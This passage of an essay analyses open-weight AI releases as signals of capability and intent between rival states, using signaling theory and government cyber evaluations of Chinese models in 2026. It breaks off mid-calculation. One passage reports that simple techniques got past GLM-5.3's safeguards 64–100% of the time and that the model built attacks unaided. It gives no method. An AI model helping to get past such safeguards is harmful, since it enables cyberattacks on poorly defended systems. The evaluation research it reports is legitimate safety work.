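# Open AI model releases as signals of capability and intent between rival states

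## What an open release is and what makes an act a signal

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched a large language model named Kimi K3. Customers could immediately use it through the company's apps and online service. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to publish the full model by 27 July for anyone to download. On 23 July, before the model could be downloaded, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well K3 could break into computer systems. Moonshot AI published the model files, which totalled 1.56 terabytes, on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

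When a country's developers release a model this way, a foreign government has to infer how capable they are and what their country intends to do with that capability. Signaling theory covers such inferences. It explains when an act by someone with private knowledge should change the beliefs of an observer who lacks that knowledge. The theory developed through work on job applicants and nuclear crises.

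### Weights, access and openness

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the system can predict text well enough to write it, and they hold much of what the model has learned, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on linked clusters of 64 or more AI chips, which limits who can use it but will not stop a rival government.

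Most people who use AI never hold a model's weights. They use an app or an application programming interface (API), which sends their text to the developer's computers and returns an answer. The developer can monitor the traffic, ban users, repair failed safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control. Moonshot, for example, cannot recall K3, though it may still change its mind about its next model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people who download a model can remove its safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

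The difference also matters to outside examiners. Before 27 July, the American and British testers could test K3 only as a hosted service provided it. CAISI notes that they ran only some of their cyber tests because of this arrangement. K3's overall cyber score put it well behind the best American models, but the score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* said that no outside researcher could confirm the parameter count or reproduce the company's benchmark results until the weights came out. The claim about benchmarks is too strong, because people can run them over an API, but they cannot tell that way exactly which model is answering or whether the same one will answer tomorrow. AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as earlier open models once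 it had the weights.

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many people hold that true *open source* also requires the training data and code, which developers seldom share. Without them, an outsider can run and modify a model but cannot see what went into it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that the public can download under a variety of licences.

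K3's licence requires a business that hosts models for others to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with saying "open weight" and avoiding "open source" in its own materials. Officials have used the terms more loosely. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) uses "open source" in its title, and President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. A rival who wants to know what a Chinese developer has given away will learn more from the licence than from official statements.

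Chinese developers publish the weights of their models more readily than American ones, though there are exceptions. The leading American developers generally keep the weights of their strongest models private. But OpenAI and Google also offer open-weight families, Meta did much to popularise open weights with its Llama models in 2023, and the start-up Thinking Machines published its first model, Inkling, the day before K3 appeared. In China, more than a dozen organisations were releasing powerful models openly by late 2025, by the count of Meinhardt and colleagues. They include Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the strongest Chinese advocates of closed models until the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Even so, the most capable models in AISI's cyber tests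 up to July 2026 were consistently closed.

### Why rivals doubt each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why a government cannot learn how strong a rival is simply by asking. He began with the question of why rational states fight at all, since war is costly and both should prefer a bargain that gives each at least what it expects from fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both know that their chances are even, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But a disagreement about relative strength can make such a bargain impossible. If each state feels certain of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 will satisfy them both.

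The two states could avoid this by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has private information about its capability and resolve and can gain by misrepresenting it. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win a concession. It may also hide its strength if revealing it would leave the state vulnerable or spoil the chance of a successful first strike.

Fearon backed this with a formal result. In the model, one state can announce anything it likes before the other decides how much to demand. If the announcement doesn't affect either side's payoffs, the other state will make the same demand whatever it hears (leaving aside cases in which it picks its demands at random). This is because if tough announcements brought softer demands, weak and strong states alike would make them, and the other state would learn nothing from them.

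Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it takes the same sacrifice, usually none, whether it is true or false. A minister's assurance that the country builds AI only for peaceful ends is cheap talk, unless the minister would suffer later for lying. Fearon allows for this exception because leaders can stake their reputations at home or abroad on what they say.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI, but gives more weight to Fearon's other cause of war, the inability of states to bind themselves to a deal. If that is the greater danger, better information will reduce the risk of war only to a limited extent, because Washington could know exactly how good Chinese models are and still fear what Beijing would do with their successors.

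### When an act is worth believing

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used education to explain what makes an act informative. An employer cannot see an applicant's ability, which is called the applicant's *type*. Suppose an able worker produces 2, a less able worker produces 1, and education changes neither amount. Education *y* costs the less able worker *y* but the able worker only *y*/2, because studying is easier for the able worker. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

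The less able worker will skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** must be above 1. The able worker will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** must be below 2. If the bar is 1.5, the able worker gets the degree and ends up with 1.25, more than the 1 on offer without it. The less able worker would end up with only 0.5, so he skips it. The types *separate*, and the employer can infer ability from the degree. If the bar is 0.8, both kinds of worker find the degree worth having, so they *pool*, and the employer can't use the degree to tell them apart.

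If study were equally costly for both workers, both would make the same choice, so expense alone does not separate them. A *costly signal* is therefore an act that a sender with the claimed trait can bear and a sender without it would not choose. Fearon sets the same condition for states, requiring a cost that a less resolute or less capable state might not want to bear. However much Moonshot spent on K3, the amount is not evidence of China's intentions unless the release would have been more costly for a hostile China than for a friendly one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts the forms of cost partly by when the sender incurs them.

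Spence also observed that a student may pursue education for the higher wage without thinking of it as signaling. Moonshot likewise had a practical reason to publish its weights. Within days of the launch it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run short of computing capacity, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company draw on capacity that others have built. An act can therefore inform a rival even when the actor didn't intend it to.

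The political scientist Robert Jervis had called evidence of that kind an *index* in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He distinguished indices from signals, which an actor can send easily. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes an index as too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to fake, and matches Jervis's pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is close but imperfect, because in current usage a *signal* is any act or statement, cheap or costly, meant to change what another party believes about the sender, whereas an index persuades whatever the sender intends. Spence took both words from Jervis. In Spence's usage, a job applicant's age is an index, because the applicant cannot change it, and a degree is a signal.

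### Capability and intent

Published weights come close to an index of capability. A rival can download them and run its own tests, and a weak model will fail those tests whatever its developer claims. Game theorists treat such cases separately from cheap talk. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a game of verifiable information as one in which each type of sender has a signal that only that type can send.

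One of Sobel's everyday examples is the framed degree in a doctor's office. The doctor does not have to display every diploma, but patients can reasonably assume that the ones on the wall are real because the penalties for forgery are large. This is *verifiable disclosure*, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Sobel adds that a diploma does not prove that the doctor is good. Likewise, a model that passes a test may do worse in actual use.

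Downloading a released model does not reveal a government's intent. A government that hoped to share technology with poorer countries and one that hoped to make foreign firms dependent on its models could both welcome the same release. An observer has to infer intent by asking whether either government would have had too much to lose by acting this way. If neither would, both act alike and the observer cannot tell them apart, which is known as pooling.

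An act can signal one quality without signaling another. Spence observed that a characteristic may be a signal for some kinds of jobs and not for others, because its cost can correlate with one ability and not another. Similarly, a release may separate strong developers from weak ones without showing a rival whether the government behind them is restrained or ambitious. It is also unclear whose intent a release would signal, because companies publish most of these models, and CSET warns that a company's interests may diverge from those of the state where it is headquartered.

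### Three readings of a release

A rival government can take a release like K3's as a credible signal because the developer has given everyone, including foreign competitors, something it could have kept and cannot take back. On this view, the sacrifice reveals a trait, perhaps confidence that better models are on the way or a preference for sharing over dominance. The inference holds only if Spence's condition is met, meaning that a developer or state without the trait would have held the model back.

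A more sceptical official will see an open release as a cheap demonstration timed for effect. Posting a finished model's files costs little compared with training it, and the developer continues to sell access. On this view, the signal lies in the choice of timing and audience. Moonshot promoted K3 at the Shanghai conference where Xi appealed for open source. That is consistent with the sceptical view but does not prove it, since companies show new products at trade events for ordinary reasons.

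The release may instead be a partial disclosure that hides something stronger. Moonshot AI called K3 its most capable model, but observers cannot verify that by downloading it, because a published model cannot show that no better one exists. *Withheld capability* is the difference between the best model a country's developers have and the best they have published. Both of Fearon's incentives apply here, since a sender can reveal enough to impress a rival while hiding enough to surprise it. An observer may underestimate a country by treating its best published model as the best it has, or overestimate it by always assuming that it has a stronger secret model.

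All of these readings can be true of a single release. A developer might publish a strong model, time the release carefully and withhold a better model. But the readings affect each other. The stronger the withheld model, the less the developer gives up by publishing the weaker one. Evidence of a much stronger withheld model would therefore weaken the claim that the release was a sacrifice, but it wouldn't change what the rival had measured in the published weights.

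## What published weights prove about capability

The US agency CAISI was able to test GLM-5.2 without help from Z.ai, the Beijing developer (also known as Zhipu AI) that released the model in June 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. Z.ai therefore could not see the test questions, swap in another model or choose which results to report.

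That makes a published model a verifiable disclosure, and what it discloses is a minimum. If testers get a downloaded model to solve a task, the model can solve it, and the country whose developers built it has at least one model that can. Written out:

measured performance ≤ what the model can do ≤ what the country's best model can do

A published model is at least as capable as tests show, because clumsy testing can hide an ability but cannot create one. The country's best model is at least as capable as any model its developers have released. Published weights therefore give a rival a lower bound on the country's capability but no upper bound.

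Public test scores can overstate the minimum capability that published weights prove. Answers to these tests circulate online, and a model that learned them in training will score higher than it would on new problems of similar difficulty. Evaluators call this contamination and guard against it with tests they keep private.

A developer's table of benchmark scores is weaker evidence of capability than published weights. The developer picks the tests, the settings and the results to print, and readers have to trust the scores until they can run the model themselves. A demonstration over an API is somewhat better, because outsiders can ask their own questions. But they cannot be sure which model is answering, and the developer can keep the questions, so an agency that runs secret tests over a rival's API risks revealing the tests.

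### From claim to check

Once a model's weights are published, a rival can check the developer's claims about it. Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

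During those two weeks, outsiders had Z.ai's scores. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company gave GLM-5.3 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and verifying flaws in source code, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, claims more than double GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks.

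Z.ai's promise to release the weights within two weeks made its table of figures more believable than an ordinary company claim, even before anyone could check it, because anyone could have exposed false figures once the weights were out. A foreign official still had some reason to discount the figures and the warning that came with them, since warning that your product is dangerously capable also advertises it.

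Z.ai did publish the weights two weeks after the announcement, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Outside tests followed quickly:

- CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
- At Anthropic, a direct competitor, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.
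- Irregular, a private security firm, saw the model complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the firm's strongest result for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October. It found more than twice the previous model's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

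The Japanese result matches the claim in Z.ai's model card. It also shows that no single government controls how the world interprets a release, because a third country with enough hardware can run the same weights.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

The developer's figures and the rival's measurements differed much more for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested that model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and published the results on 1 May. Two of the benchmarks were not public. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The other was a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

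CAISI first checked its installation of the model by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This reduced the chance that a faulty setup would make the model look weak.

To combine the nine results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

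p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the difficulty cancels out. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the observed results, weighting domains equally and benchmarks equally within each domain.

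CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 points multiplies the odds by three. V4 Pro received 800 points. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, received 1260, and the margin of error on each was 28. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 12.5, and V4 Pro succeeds about 7% of the time. (CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold change per 400 points. That makes the ratio about 14 to 1 and still gives about 7%.)

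The same gap makes less difference to scores on easy tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99% of the time, the formula predicts 89% for V4 Pro. CAISI's results fit this pattern. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, within three points of GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and 46% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

This helps explain how DeepSeek and CAISI could disagree so widely without either publishing a false number. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek's report did not feature, and CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing any results.

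A single ability score doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on one science benchmark and 16 points behind it on PortBench. A government that cared mainly about hacking would want only the cyber score, and CAISI has since fitted a separate scale for cyber ability.

### A rising floor

CAISI has evaluated Chinese open-weight models since 2025, and its reports show what these releases have established about capability over time. The last column of the table gives the scores CAISI measured on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of how well models fix real software bugs.

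| Model | CAISI's report | Comparison with American models | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best on almost every benchmark | 55% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software tasks | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Level with GPT-5, eight months older | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2, six months older | 75% |
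| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only: above GLM-5.2, far below the leaders | – |

In the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models, including R1, and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American lead was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI nevertheless wrote that the release "signals growing depth" in China's AI sector, because more Chinese companies could now build models at the domestic frontier. A single set of weights could not have supported that inference, which depends on how many companies can produce such models.

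Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test Z.ai could not have trained for. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified but fell 36 points behind it on PortBench. Contamination could explain the difference, and so could training aimed at the kind of problem public tests contain.

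CAISI and AISI ran two main cyber tests on Kimi K3's hosted service. One was ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome on this benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved it on none of the flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

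The second test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. That one success matters more than the average for estimating K3's minimum capability, because it proves that K3 can sometimes complete the attack unaided. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies only to small and poorly protected systems.

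### Why estimates of the lag differ

CAISI's measurements come from an interested party. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and when it published its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the White House had ousted two CAISI directors and that the agency had been blocked from publishing model assessments. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Its 2025 reports covered that subject, but its GLM-5.2 report does not.

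An agency under such pressure might skew a result or withhold an unwelcome one. Open weights protect against skewed results, because anyone can rerun a public test, but not against withheld ones. Chinese researchers also can't check CAISI's results on PortBench, which is kept secret to prevent contamination. But V4 Pro also trailed on CTF-Archive, a hacking benchmark that CAISI has made public, with an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%.

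Other testers broadly support CAISI's cyber findings. Using different tasks, CAISI and Britain's AISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. Britain is an American ally, so its agreement is less persuasive than a neutral country's would be. The nonprofit SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI has also published findings favorable to China. It reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more.

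A more technical worry is that testers may fail to get the best out of a foreign model. Evaluators call the effort to do so elicitation, and it covers the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. All of these can change the result:

- GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.
- Its ExploitBench score was 21% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment of K3 two weeks later.
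- When researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex a larger budget and reran the hacking tasks it had failed, the length of task that it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

CAISI says it uses the settings each Chinese developer recommends, gives every model the same budget and tool setup, and reproduces some of the developer's own scores. AISI concedes that it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. But when it repeated its narrow cyber tests with 50 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt, each open model still matched the same closed ones. In their joint K3 tests, both institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards. This raises American scores above what an ordinary customer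 would see, but it is the right choice for comparing what two countries can do.

Neither institute could account for what further training would add. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the gains to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench two months after GLM-5.2 came out. A government that had treated GLM-5.2's score of 24% as a fair estimate of Z.ai's ability, rather than a minimum, would have been badly wrong by August.

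Public rankings tend to show a smaller gap than CAISI does. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on a broad index kept by the research group Epoch AI. That is half of CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, but Epoch AI compares the best open models with the best closed ones, while CAISI compares China with the United States. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* ranks that model eighth of 181 on another public index. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) went further, describing GLM-5.2's agentic abilities as rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks before CAISI placed its overall ability level with GPT-5.2.

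Cyber estimates do not follow this pattern. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than Epoch AI's general index had shown for open models overall.

Much of this disagreement may come from expressing differences in ability as months. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven non-cyber benchmarks that CAISI reported for both. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released that December. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking and CAISI had changed its mix of tests, but four months is a large gap for two models that scored so similarly on the other benchmarks.

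A lag also measures only how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, which is weak evidence of when the follower will reach the leader's current level. GLM-5.2 was four months behind by the Opus 4.6 comparison, but in those four months Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. A rival can be confident that Chinese developers had reached at least the level of GPT-5.2 by June 2026, but should be much less confident about any specific estimate of the lag in months.

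### Chips, data and distillation

Published weights contain little information about how a model was trained. Anyone who downloads K3 can count its parameters and study its structure, but cannot tell from the weights which chips Moonshot AI used, how much it spent or what text it trained on. Similarly, nobody could confirm DeepSeek's training-cost figure for R1 by downloading the model.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has made accusations about these hidden facts. He alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under American export controls. The Decoder reported that he also accused the company of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to him, Moonshot trained K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese developers of distilling their models.

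The Decoder argues that K3's test results support the charge that it was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but few exploits. A model trained on them would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did.

K3's scores are weak evidence that its developer relied on Fable, because a company that built its model independently and paid little attention to exploits would get the same scores. Z.ai more than doubled its exploitation results between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, and wrote in the model card that the cyber gains came faster than it expected. A low cyber score may therefore show only that a developer has not yet done this kind of post-training. Logs of who queried Fable, and how often, would be far better evidence,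 but Anthropic holds them and they are not included with K3's weights.

The dispute matters to a rival because distillation changes what it can infer from a release about the developer's future progress. Suppose a developer is either a builder, which can reach a given level of ability unaided, or a follower, which can reach it only after a leader has put a model of that level on sale and the follower has collected its answers. Both can publish the same weights, so a rival cannot tell from the release which type it faces. The weights establish the same minimum present ability in either case, because a distilled model that can break into a network is as dangerous as any other that can. But if the leader stopped selling access, a builder would keep improving, while a follower would slow down or stall.

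The two types overlap. Training a model as large as K3 takes a lot of hardware and engineering skill wherever the training data comes from, so K3 would still be evidence of real ability even if distillation were proven. A lag of four to eight months fits either type, because followers would trail the leader by however long copying took, and builders with fewer chips might trail by just as much. The narrowing that AISI measured could mean that Chinese developers have become better at building or quicker at copying.

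A Chinese developer could show that it does not depend on copying American models by keeping pace after losing access to them, or by publishing a model that beats everything the Americans have offered on tests it could not have prepared for. The closest evidence so far is Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, an area where filters on American models should make copying harder. The margin was 0.7 percentage points, on a test that Z.ai chose and ran itself.

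## Whether giving weights away is a costly signal of intent

After testing a published model, a rival trying to judge the releasing government's intent has to work out what that government lost by releasing it, and whether a government with worse intentions would have accepted the same loss. Political scientists classify these signaling costs by when the sender incurs them and by whether the sender's later conduct changes their size.

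### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a threat or commitment believable. One is to *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. The other is to *tie hands* by creating a penalty that the leader will suffer only for failing to follow through, for instance because voters would punish backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that the model's logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

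Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two signals differ in two respects at once. The sender pays a sunk cost now, whatever happens next. The sender pays a tied-hands cost later, and only after breaking its word. Separating the two respects gives four combinations:

| | Owed whatever the sender does later | Depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
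| **Paid now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost | Tied hands |

An *installment cost* is a fixed cost that the sender will pay in the future. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. A *reducible cost* is paid at once, but the sender can recover it by doing what it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis gets value from them only if it fights, so the shelters make its threat to fight more believable. Quek adds that most real signals mix several kinds of cost.

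In December 2017 Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over a piece of territory. Each person then read one description of what the threat cost X. In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had paid and could not recover the money. In the reducible version X had paid and would get everything back by carrying out the threat. Quek set the cost at 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and asked how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average answers were:

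| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tied hands made the threat more credible only when the cost was high. A cost of 2 did no better than no cost. The pattern was weaker for installment costs, where a cost of 10 beat a cost of 2 but did not significantly beat no cost. Quek takes this to mean that people discount future costs. Reducible costs were the exception, raising credibility by almost a point even when they were small. Quek conjectures that people expect a sender to recover what it has spent.

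Comparisons along each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. At a cost of zero, all four threats were materially the same, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording itself probably influenced participants. The participants were also ordinary Americans judging a threat, whereas an open release would have to persuade foreign officials of friendly intent. Quek cites a study in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, which makes the use of ordinary participants less of a concern but doesn't show whether the results apply to friendly signals.

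If the pattern does carry over, a small gift may earn no trust. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal can even reveal that the sender is unwilling to send the full one. A country whose developers published minor models and kept everything valuable private might then get no more credit than a country that published nothing.

### What a release costs

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses some revenue, because other companies can host the model and charge less for it. It also loses secrets, because competitors can study the model's structure and build on its parameters. These losses are permanent, whether or not the developer's government later turns hostile.

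Only what a developer gives up by publishing a model can make the release a costly signal. The cost of training does not count, because the developer spends that money whether it publishes the model or sells access to it. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion paper from India's Takshashila Institution, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million.

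A promise to keep publishing weights would tie a developer's hands if breaking it hurt the developer. Customers who built products on its models are the most likely to punish it, but they seem tolerant. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026) reports that Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing the weights. Qwen models have still passed a billion downloads. A developer that intends to publish each new model but hasn't promised to faces installment costs, which it can stop incurring at any time. Quek points out that others may not believe such costs will continue unless the sender's hands are also tied in some way.

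An open release could also be a reducible cost, which worked as a signal in Quek's experiment even when small. Alibaba gives Qwen away, and many of the developers who build on it pay for Alibaba's cloud computing. If those customers would leave as soon as Alibaba closed its models, the company would have to stay open to recover what it had given up, and an observer could rely on it to do so. But Kotasthane and colleagues argue that once foreign businesses depend on Chinese cloud services, Alibaba and its peers will be able to move them from free downloads to paid access. In that case, Alibaba would earn more from its free releases after it stopped making them.

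### When holding back is the costly act

*Decoding Intentions*, which Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote for CSET in 2023, applied Quek's scheme to AI. One of its case studies compares how OpenAI and Anthropic chose to release their language models. OpenAI published a "system card" on the risks of GPT-4 when it launched the model. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a product of similar ability. The report treats the delay as the more convincing sign of a commitment to safety because Anthropic gave up revenue, which the report classes as an installment cost.

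Anthropic's delay in launching Claude was somewhat informative, since a company that cared only about being first would have been less willing to wait. But it was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do later, because within about a year of the launch the company was releasing models that it described as at the frontier.

The case also shows that openness is not always the generous choice. Anthropic's sacrifice was to withhold, and it withheld again in April 2026. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because it judged the model too good at hacking for a broad release. Developers can therefore claim restraint either for giving up an advantage or for keeping a danger out of circulation. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that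 a signal is effective only if its audience understands it as intended. Open weights have no settled meaning, so a rival must decide which trait it is trying to detect before it can judge whether a release is evidence of that trait.

### The condition for credibility

Suppose the trait is restraint, and a rival wants to know whether a state is restrained or ambitious. A restrained state would be content without an exclusive lead in AI, and an ambitious state wants one so that it can dominate others. A release tells the two apart if

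cost to a restrained state ≤ benefit of being believed < cost to an ambitious state.

The left-hand part of the condition means that a restrained state gains from the release, and the right-hand part means that an ambitious one loses. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the condition.

Suppose a state that leads the world in AI would gain 10 if a rival believed it was restrained. By publishing its best model, it would lose 4 in revenue and secrets. An ambitious state would also lose an exclusive lead that it values at 11, for a total loss of 15. A restrained state would therefore publish, because it gains 10 − 4 = 6, while an ambitious state would not, because it would end up with 10 − 15 = −5. A rival that initially thought the two types equally likely can conclude from the release that the state is restrained.

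Now take a state that trails. Its releases bring in customers, fame and talent worth more than the revenue they give up, so publishing has a cost of −3 for the restrained type, which is a profit of 3. An ambitious state in the same position has no lead over the front-runner to lose. It might give up a small advantage over other countries, worth 2, so its cost is −1, still a profit. Both types publish, and would do so even if nobody drew any conclusion from it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the state is restrained after a release is

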